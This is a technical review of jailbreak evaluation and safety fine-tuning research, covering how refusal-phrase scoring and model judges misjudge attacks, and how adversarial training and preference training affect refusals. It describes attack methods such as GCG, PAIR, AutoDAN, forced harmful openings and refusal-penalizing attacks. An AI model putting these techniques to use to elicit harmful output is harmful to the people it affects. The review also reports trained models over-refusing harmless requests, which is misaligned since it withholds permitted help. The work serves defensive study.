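Zhou and colleagues describe two errors in scoring responses by refusal phrases. The model may avoid every refusal phrase but say nothing useful, or it may provide the harmful content and add a disclaimer at the end, so the response is scored as a refusal.

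An attack that penalizes refusal phrases makes the first error much more likely. The penalty pushes answers from the bottom row of the table to the top row, whichever column they are in. If it only turned plain refusals into evasive answers, the measured success rate would still rise, even though no one had received harmful help. The score is no longer an independent check on the attack, because the score and the attack's objective both depend on the same kind of phrase.

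In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) warned about this problem more generally. They found that several earlier papers had scored attacks with the same measure that the attacks optimized. To avoid this, they trained two classifiers, one for attackers to use during the search and another for the final score. The separation is imperfect, since the search classifier also made 26 of the final classifier's 41 errors on their human-labeled answers.

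Zhou and colleagues had people label 300 answers and tested refusal matching and two other methods on 200 of them. Refusal matching had an accuracy of 0.74, a trained classifier 0.80, and their own method, which combines a test for contradictions with two language-model judges, 0.82. Their method got about 16 more answers right than refusal matching but only about four more than the classifier, which is too few to rank those two.

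Mazeika and colleagues found an accuracy similar to 0.74 for refusal matching, which agreed with human labels 70% of the time, compared with 93% for their classifier. When an answer began with a refusal and then did the harmful thing anyway, refusal matching was right only 45% of the time, compared with 96% for the classifier. When the answer was a random harmless paragraph, it was right only 28% of the time, compared with 98%. The measured success rate also changed by up to 30% depending on how long an answer the model was allowed to write, probably in part because a short limit cuts off disclaimers that come late in the answer.

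The errors also persist when averaged across attacks. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), people rated 1,361 answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusal matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of the 17 jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated highest tended to be among the less useful ones. Souly and colleagues suggest that this happens because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. The model may then answer without refusing but make little sense.

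Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026, when they scored eight attacks on three open models in three ways. The table gives the share of 150 cases (50 requests to each model) that each method counted as successful:

| Attack | Refusal matching | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
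| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first when scored by refusal matching and last when scored by the judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers contain no refusal, but they also contain nothing harmful that the user hadn't already written.

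Their results also show the opposite error, in which refusal matching misses a successful attack. With persuasive rewording on Vicuna, refusal matching counted 46 of 50 requests as successes, while the judge counted all 50. For the other four requests, every answer contained a refusal phrase, but the judge rated at least one as useful. But Nguyen and colleagues did not check the judge against human labels, and the classifier's results for this attack differed sharply from the judge's. The table shows that which attack looks strongest can depend on the score used, but it does not show which score is right.

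### How researchers score answers now

Most current methods have a language model read the request and the answer together. Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT rubric is still common. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

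Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.50)/2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores zero, and so does a cooperative answer with the lowest rating on both scales. In the original comparison, the rubric's scores were on average only 0.01 higher than the human ratings.

The StrongREJECT score measures whether an answer would help an attacker, which depends on the model's ability as well as its willingness. HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) instead counts an answer if the model clearly tried to do what the user asked, even if, for example, its code has errors. StrongREJECT is more informative for estimating misuse. The HarmBench standard is more relevant to whether a penalty changed what a model is disposed to do, since a clumsy attempt to help is still compliance.

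Researchers have also adapted the rubric in ways that affect what "refusal" means:

- *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applied it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, but showed the judge only the final answer. A model that worked out harmful details in its reasoning and then declined would therefore count as refusing.
- *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) used only the refusal part of the rubric to calculate a refusal rate. The instructions also count an answer as a refusal if it has no relevant content or gives no specific help, so evasive chatter and an explicit "no" get the same label.

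That second choice corrects the main error of refusal matching, but it doesn't distinguish a model that declines from one that fails. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, separates the two by having the judge label each answer as harmful compliance, explicit refusal or deflection. Deflection covers answers that neither help nor refuse, often because the model seems not to have understood. Three native speakers per language also labeled a sample of answers to check the judge. The deflection label is the most useful one for studying a penalty on refusal phrases, because a rise in deflection with no rise in harmful compliance would mean that the attack had removed the words of refusal without producing harmful content.

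Researchers still use refusal matching, mostly because it is free. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 answers. It acknowledged the errors this causes and also reported results from a language-model judge. Refusal matching is more defensible for comparing how models respond to the same requests than for scoring an attack built to avoid such phrases.

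Language-model judges can also be unreliable. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, the success rates reported by two recently released safety judges differed by about 30% on two of the models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from attacked models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest became the weakest after a correction for false alarms.

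Those results come from a deliberately difficult sample. To save effort, the human labelers saw only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Accuracy would be higher on everything a model writes. The study can measure false alarms among flagged answers, but it provides almost no evidence about harmful answers that the StrongREJECT judge missed.

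*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a much more encouraging check on a broader sample. Two people labeled 300 answers from the conditions behind the paper's main claims, judging meaningful help, refusal and coherence separately. They agreed about 90% of the time on help and on refusal. The main judge marked five answers as compliant that both people considered safe, and made no errors in the other direction. A judge can therefore work well in one experiment and badly in another, and in both of these studies its errors tended to exaggerate the attacker's success. Anyone testing a penalty on refusal phrases needs human labels for answers produced under that penalty, including some that the judge marked as safe.

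## Safety fine-tuning that penalizes harmful answers

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model and trains it to respond safely to each attack. Several versions also penalize the harmful answer that the attack aimed for, which lowers its probability much as attackers lower the probability of refusals.

### The three losses of R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) alongside HarmBench in 2024. R2D2 is now mostly of historical interest, but later methods kept its structure.

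Building one GCG attack from scratch takes about 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is too slow for a training loop. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them as training goes on. At each step it draws eight prompts, runs five steps of GCG on each against the current weights, and then updates the model. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Each update minimizes the sum of three losses:

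| Loss | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Toward loss | −log P(refusal) | Raises a fixed refusal after an attacked request |
| Away loss | −log(1 − P(harmful answer)) | Lowers the harmful text that GCG aimed for |
| Utility loss | −log P(good answer) | Ordinary instruction tuning on harmless conversations |

The away loss directly opposes GCG, and the toward loss trains the model to refuse instead of producing the harmful text. Neither loss penalizes the model for refusing everything, so the utility loss is also needed.

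*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer attacked requests the way it answers the same requests without the attack, usually with a refusal. The original model complied with 80.0% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. After one round of training, it complied with 40.4% if the training included harmless conversations and 1.2% if it didn't. After three rounds with harmless conversations, compliance fell to 3.6%. The training had no loss term penalizing harmful answers, so teaching a model to refuse can be enough to cause over-refusal.

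Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that R2D2 preserved general performance, but later tests cast doubt on this conclusion.

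### Attacking embeddings instead of text

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search over text with an attack that needs much less computation. A model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Because embeddings can change by any amount, while text can change only by whole tokens, an attacker can use gradients to shift the embeddings toward values that make a harmful answer likely. The shifted embeddings need not correspond to any real word.

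Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes ten such steps per example and keeps each shift within a small radius. It then updates the weights with a toward loss, an away loss and a utility loss. By their count, one attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and a whole training run takes at least 299 times less computation. That count assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues reported 500, so the real saving may be smaller.

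CAT's away loss is log p, the gradient ascent loss. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and when training pushed it too low, models stopped answering harmless requests. The toward loss caused similar problems. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore gave each loss a cut-off, below which its slope drops to a thousandth of normal. The inequality in their printed formula is reversed, but their appendix describes the intended rule. The cut-offs are −5 for the away loss, where p is 0.0067, and 0.5 for the toward loss, where the refusal has a probability of 0.61.

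A second method, CAPO, needs no utility data. It adapts IPO, a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the safe and harmful answers instead of an ever wider one. With the usual setting, training stops widening the gap once the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful answer's is about 7.4 times what it was in the original model.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested these methods on the first 40 requests in HarmBench's test set and on 40 separate harmless requests. Each request therefore accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the score on its set.

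| Model | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
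| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts. The table lists a rate of 99%, which is impossible with 40 requests, and it gives PAIR's success against R2D2 as 60%, while the paper's text gives 40%. Overall, it is still clear that training on embedding attacks protected models well against GCG and AutoDAN, but protection against PAIR varied widely.

Including attacks in training was essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the preference loss but without attacks, GCG's success rate rose by one request for one model and fell by one request for the other. NPO without attacks did no better. Penalizing a harmful answer to a plain request apparently does little to make that answer unlikely when an attack is added to the request.

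### Two forms of the away loss

Xhonneux and colleagues briefly described the experiment most relevant to token penalties, in which they replaced log p with R2D2's log(1 − p) as the away loss. This made the trade-off between robustness and usefulness considerably worse, and they could not find a model that was robust and still somewhat useful. They gave no numbers and didn't say which models or settings they tried, so it is hard to tell how general the failure is.

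This result is easy to misread because "unlikelihood" refers to two different losses. Xhonneux and colleagues use the name for their own loss, in which the term that pushes the model away from harmful answers is log p. Welleck and colleagues introduced the name for log(1 − p), which is the form that failed.

The failure is surprising because log p is the loss that caused collapse in unlearning, while −log(1 − p) has less effect on the model as p approaches zero. R2D2 also used −log(1 − p) and produced a robust model. The two results may not conflict, though, because the R2D2 model answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests, and Xhonneux and colleagues argued that it was not robust and useful at the same time.

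The cut-offs could also explain the difference. Xhonneux and colleagues chose a cut-off of −5 for log p, but it would never take effect with the replacement loss, −log(1 − p), which never falls below zero. They didn't say whether they chose new cut-offs or weights for the replacement. If they kept the old ones, they compared a tuned loss with an untuned one.

It also matters whether p is the probability of one token or of the whole harmful answer. Suppose the answer has 20 tokens, all equally probable. The table gives the size of the gradient on each token's logit:

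| Probability of each token | log p | −log(1 − p), token by token | −log(1 − P), whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | practically 0 |

If −log(1 − p) is computed separately for each token, it would push at nearly full strength on every token, including commas, whenever a strong embedding attack made the whole answer likely. This might damage the model's ordinary writing. If the loss is computed once for the whole answer, it pushes gently throughout and hardly at all once each token's probability reaches 0.5, so most of the training effect would have to come from the toward loss. Both papers write the loss for the whole answer, but the notation doesn't establish which version their code computed.

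R2D2 and CAT also started from different kinds of models. R2D2 trained a base model while it was still learning to hold conversations, while CAT applied low-rank updates, which restrict how the weights can change, to models that were already instruction-tuned.

Only the cut-offs were tested in a later experiment. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, repeated CAT on six models. The original cut-offs did a lot of damage, so they relaxed them to 1 for the toward loss and −3 for the away loss. To measure usefulness, they had a language model compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, where a 50% win rate means equal quality.

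| Model | Win rate before CAT | Original cut-offs | Looser cut-offs | GCG success before CAT | GCG success, looser cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 23.6% | 36.7% | 84.6% | 12.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 12.1% | 15.8% | 74.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.7% | 67.5% | 41.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 52.5% | 45.7% | 11.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 71.1% | 77.1% | 71.2% | 20.6% |
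| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 18.0% |

The looser cut-offs helped four models, made almost no difference to Llama-2 and hurt Llama-3.1. Fu and Wang changed both cut-offs together and did not report robustness with the original ones, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the away loss. It does show that the form Xhonneux and colleagues preferred can severely reduce the quality of written answers. Multiple-choice scores can evidently hold up despite this, since CAT lowered Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only from 54.3% to 50.7% in Xhonneux and colleagues' own tests.

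Fu and Wang also proposed a variant that discourages very large and very small singular values in the embedding matrix. It raised Vicuna's win rate to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose to 16.4%. The variant also cut the combined weight of the toward and away losses from 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain much of the improvement in win rate. On Llama-3.1, the win rate fell to 29.7%.

### Harmless requests phrased like harmful ones

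Most requests in HarmBench are commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues suspected that models were learning to refuse requests for their grammar as well as their content, so they wrote the 40 harmless requests as commands too, such as "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to kill a linux process". They checked the answers by hand.

R2D2's score of 42.5% supports their suspicion. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a command to explain how to build a bomb but answered when asked politely. Its refusals depended at least partly on phrasing, so the training had not taught it to refuse harmful requests consistently.

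When Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased the HarmBench requests politely, R2D2 complied with 12.5% and the CAT version of Mistral with 15%, while the CAT version of Zephyr complied with none. The true rates may be higher, because the classifier that scored the answers missed several harmful ones.

Testers had missed this problem on the usual benchmarks because they often run them without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the original Zephyr. With it, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions. The CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, even though it had answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests. A test of 40 requests can reveal severe over-refusal, but passing it is weak evidence that a model doesn't over-refuse.

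The toward loss may contribute to the problem. CAT and CAPO always use "Sorry, I can't do that." as the safe answer, and R2D2 also uses a fixed refusal. A model can lower this loss by giving the same refusal after any command, without representing what makes a request harmful. This is plausible because a stock refusal became tied to a single word in the question in Kim and Kim's experiments.

Distributional adversarial training, a 2026 method that also penalizes harmful answers, can greatly narrow the range of a model's answers. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 answers to harmful requests from a model trained this way, and 99.7% were identical. For the original model, the most common answer made up 0.03% of answers.

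The away loss could strengthen this effect through squeezing if the fixed refusal has become the model's most likely output. Xhonneux and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit their observation that too much away loss stopped models from answering harmless requests.

Other defenses also have to balance vulnerability to attacks against over-refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that defense training lowered attack success but raised over-refusal, and that changing how much harmful examples counted in training reduced the over-refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a method that, during training, sometimes removes an internal signal associated with refusal so that the model learns to refuse without it. Removing the signal too rarely left the model vulnerable to attacks, and removing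 it too often caused over-refusal.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training applies the attack to the model's hidden activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of to the embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted version, in which each training example has a prompt, a harmless answer and a harmful one. The attack is a small change to the activations, chosen to make the harmful answer likely. Training then teaches the model to behave well despite that change. In an earlier, untargeted version, the change was chosen only to make the good answer less likely, without aiming for a particular harmful one.

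Akhondzadeh and colleagues used 100 harmful requests to test a released Llama-3-8B model that had this training. GCG's success rate was 11%, compared with 59% on the original model, and PAIR's was 56%, compared with 70%. But for 92 of the requests, at least one of 1,024 prompts written by another type of language model succeeded. Compliance with the harmless prompts in XSTest fell from 80.0% to 52.8%.

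Even a model that usually refuses can fail this test, because it allows over a thousand attempts per request. The model trained with distributional adversarial training failed on only 15 requests, though it complied with even fewer harmless prompts (42.4%). These are finished models with different training data and losses, so the comparison doesn't show whether an away loss caused either result.

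### DOOR: refusing after an unsafe opening

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, came closer to separating the two halves. Their method, DOOR, doesn't search for attacks during training. It takes a harmful answer, cuts it off after a random number of tokens and places this fragment at the start of the model's own answer. The toward loss then trains the model to continue with a refusal:

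−log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

The away loss applies negative preference optimization (NPO) to the harmful answer. A third loss trains on ordinary instructions and has a weight of 0.8, while the two safety losses together have a weight of 0.2. The original model wrote the refusals, so they vary with the request. To get harmful answers, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. In total, they used 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions.

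In DOOR, unlike in DPO, only the penalty fades as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and training keeps pushing the model toward the refusal until the refusal is likely. With DOOR's setting of β = 0.5, the penalty falls to 18% of its initial strength once the harmful answer is 100 times less likely than at the start of training.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on refusals after unsafe openings without the NPO penalty. Comparing this refusal-only model with DOOR is the nearest thing to an experiment that removes the away loss alone. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

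| Training | Forced opening success | GCG success | AutoDAN success | Multi-turn attack success | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Refusals only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

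Most of the improvement came from refusal training, which nearly eliminated the weakness to forced openings and left little for the penalty to improve. Against GCG, the penalty removed about a third of the successes that remained after refusal training. It did the same on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where GCG's success rate fell from 15.6% to 10.6%. However, multi-turn attacks on Gemma succeeded slightly more often with the penalty (52.5%) than without it (50.5%).

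An ablation that used NPO without refusal training left models about as vulnerable to forced openings as DPO did. A penalty can make the original harmful answer unlikely without teaching the model to return to a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues built the GCG and AutoDAN attacks against the original models and reused them on every trained version. An attacker who optimized against the trained model itself would probably do better, so the penalty's benefit against such an attack is unknown.

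The over-refusal figures are also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report using 350 safe prompts from XSTest, which has only 250. Their original Llama-3-8B refused 40.9%, about twice the share that Akhondzadeh and colleagues found for the same model. Some of the prompts may have been unsafe ones the model should refuse. The penalty appears to have had little effect on over-refusal, but the evidence is weak.

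### Giving key refusal tokens more weight

W-DOOR, the weighted version, addresses the problem that a refusal consists mostly of ordinary words. It multiplies the likelihood loss on each refusal token by

(probability under a DPO-trained model / probability under the reference model)^(1/τ)

where τ controls how much the weights vary. Zhao and colleagues used τ = 5. If the DPO-trained model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.64 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the ratio is 32 and the weight is 2. A word that is equally likely under both gets a weight of 1. In practice, the method gave more weight to words such as "cannot" when they followed a harmful opening. Without those openings in the data, the weights mostly failed to pick out meaningful refusal words.

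W-DOOR was the most robust version overall, but it refused 44.0% of XSTest prompts, compared with 40.7% for DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the randomly cut openings were harmless, so the model learned to switch to a refusal when it had no reason to.

The token weights may not account for all of the added robustness. As Zhao and colleagues write the losses, W-DOOR also applies NPO to each harmful token separately, rather than to the whole answer. If training makes each of 100 tokens 10% less likely, the penalty on the whole answer falls to about 1% of its initial strength, while the penalties on individual tokens remain at about 97%. That would help to explain why W-DOOR suppressed harmful text better at later positions, an effect that Zhao and colleagues attribute to the lower weight on unimportant refusal words. An ablation that combines the token weights with the whole-answer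 penalty would separate the two explanations.

Their other ablations clarify which parts matter:

- Training without unsafe openings made models much more vulnerable to forced openings. Adding the openings helped DPO less than it helped ordinary refusal training.
- Changing τ, using a sigmoid to compute the weights or replacing the reference model with a jailbroken one made little difference to robustness.
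- Using plain gradient ascent to unlearn harmful answers greatly reduced scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning.

CAT can produce a working model even though it uses log p, as gradient ascent does. This may be because CAT's cut-offs almost stop training from lowering the harmful answer's probability once it is low enough. NPO's fading weight has the same effect in DOOR. Such a limit may matter more than the exact form of the penalty, but it cannot by itself explain why log(1 − p), which also fades, failed in CAT.

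## Preference training that pushes down a rejected answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Suppose training cuts the probability of the preferred answer from 0.20 to 0.10 and that of the rejected answer from 0.10 to 0.01. The preferred answer was twice as likely as the rejected one and is now ten times as likely, so the loss has improved. But the combined probability of the two answers has fallen by 0.19, which must have gone to other answers.

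In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse. When a developer trains a model to refuse, the displacement is catastrophic if probability shifts from the refusal to a harmful answer.

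### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues began with a very small case in which each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They trained each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
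|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", three forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
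| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest drop in a preferred answer's probability was harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved nearly all of the probability of "Yes" to tokens with the same meaning, such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" with a space in front. The harmful cases occurred when the preferred and rejected words were close in meaning. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" almost eliminated the probability of "No" and sharply raised that of "Yes".

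Earlier work attributed displacement to too little model capacity, to training with many examples or long answers, or to the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues found displacement even when training on one prompt with one-token answers, which makes the first two explanations unlikely. They also found it in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning, and when they used IPO instead of DPO.

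### Why the opposite answer can gain

This result is possible because training can't move each logit separately in a real model. If it could, DPO on one-token answers would change only the logits of the preferred and rejected tokens, because its two halves cancel out on every other logit.

A model computes a logit by multiplying two vectors. One is the hidden vector, which summarizes the text so far. The other is the token's output vector (its "unembedding"), which is the same in every context. If w₊ and w₋ are the output vectors of the preferred and the rejected token, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction w₊ − w₋. Every other token's logit then changes too, in proportion to

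w · (w₊ − w₋)

where w is that token's own output vector. The tokens that gain most are those whose output vectors align with the difference between the preferred and the rejected token.

In an invented example with two-number vectors, the difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0), and training moves the hidden vector by (1, 0).

| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
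|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| "Yes" | (2, 0) | +2 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The loss has improved because "No" has gone from 16 times as likely as "Never" to about 43 times as likely. But "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving away from it means moving toward agreement, which favors "Yes". Both words have a 1 in the second position, which cancels out of the difference, so training does not reinforce it.

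With "Yes" and "No", much less cancels out. The difference points mostly toward the meaning of the preferred word, so other forms of that word become more likely.

Training also changes the output vectors themselves, which raises the preferred token's logit directly. Displacement occurs only when the effect through the hidden vector is stronger. Razin and colleagues proved that, at any moment in training, the preferred token does worse the larger this sum is:

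w₊ · w₋ + Σ p · w · (w₊ − w₋)

The first term measures how similar the two tokens are. The second adds up the effects of all other tokens, each weighted by its current probability p. The proof assumes that training can change hidden vectors freely, although in a real network they depend on shared weights.

### A similarity score for whole answers

In a longer answer, the model computes a new hidden vector before each token. The preferred answer's fall then also depends on how well the hidden vectors of the two answers line up. From this, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

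CHES = S₊ · S₋ − |S₊|²

S₊ is the sum of the hidden vectors across the preferred answer, and S₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means the model processes the two answers more similarly. The exact theory gives each pair of hidden vectors its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Most of these coefficients were positive in practice, so the score sets them all to one.

To test the CHES score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each subset separately. The higher a subset's CHES score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring subset it rose.

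Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause it. When Razin and colleagues chose the subsets by edit distance, preferred answers became more likely in almost all of them, and the few drops were minor. Comparing only the last hidden vector of each answer also failed to predict displacement. The failure of edit distance matters for refusals because two refusals can share few words and still have nearly the same hidden vectors.

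CHES gives a long rejected answer a high score just for being long, because hidden vectors in current models nearly always have positive inner products with each other. For their work on refusals, Razin and colleagues therefore used a version that averages the hidden vectors instead of adding them.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The main experiment trained two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, solely to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a reward model (a model that rates answers) chose the winner.

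Both models already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Most of the data therefore trained the model to prefer one refusal to another.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but held-out prompts showed similar drops. The models were trained without helpfulness data, which could have counteracted the drops.

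Some pairs contained two non-refusals, and training on those directly rewards a non-refusal, which could itself lower refusal rates. Razin and colleagues therefore trained on pairs of refusals and pairs of non-refusals separately, and refusal rates dropped in both cases. The run on pairs of refusals is the strongest evidence that penalizing one refusal's wording weakened refusal in general, because every answer it rewarded or penalized was a refusal.

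The figures count only refusals, so they don't show how much of the drop came from models actually giving harmful answers. Razin and colleagues do give examples of requests that a model refused twice before training and complied with afterward. They don't claim that refusals always drop. DPO has worked well in many alignment projects, and these results come from two small models from 2024.

### Remedies

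Razin and colleagues compared three changes to the training, and all three prevented the drop in refusals:

- Filtering kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores.
- An added likelihood term in the loss rewarded the preferred answer directly.
- A different dataset used answers from a wide range of models, with labels from people.

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did, but it requires discarding most of the pairs, whereas the likelihood term lets a developer keep them all. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping fewer, and refusal rates fell again beyond that.

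Much of the benefit of CHES may come from removing pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, which tended to score high and made up most of the pairs the filter removed. A developer who already has the labels could drop such pairs without computing any hidden vectors. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) did nearly the same on another safety dataset, removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe, and reported a much higher safety rate. This supports the explanation only partly, because that dataset preferred the more helpful answer when both were safe, so removing those pairs also removed training unrelated to safety.

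The advice to use distinct pairs seems to conflict with research on wrong answers. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible but incorrect answers had more influence than other negative examples, and that training on correct answers alone did little to make these plausible errors less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this idea by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

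The conflict is smaller than it looks. Hamdan and Yuret used multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to rank the listed options, so it matters less if probability shifts to an unlisted answer. A near miss is also still wrong, so it differs from the right answer in the respect that counts, while two refusals of the same request don't differ in whether they refuse. For safety data, the two answers should probably differ in the behavior the developer wants to change, however similar they are otherwise.

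Two later remedies change the training method instead of the data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, shrink the penalty on a rejected answer that is already unlikely. They multiply its term in the DPO loss by

σ((average log-probability per token − floor) / τ)

where σ is the sigmoid function, and the floor and τ are settings. The weight is one-half at the floor and approaches zero below it. On COCO, an image-captioning benchmark, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 142.6 on the CIDEr measure with this method and 136.9 with ordinary DPO. The method would probably have done little for the refusal experiment. There the models had written the rejected refusals themselves, so most of these answers were not unlikely, and the weight would have stayed high.

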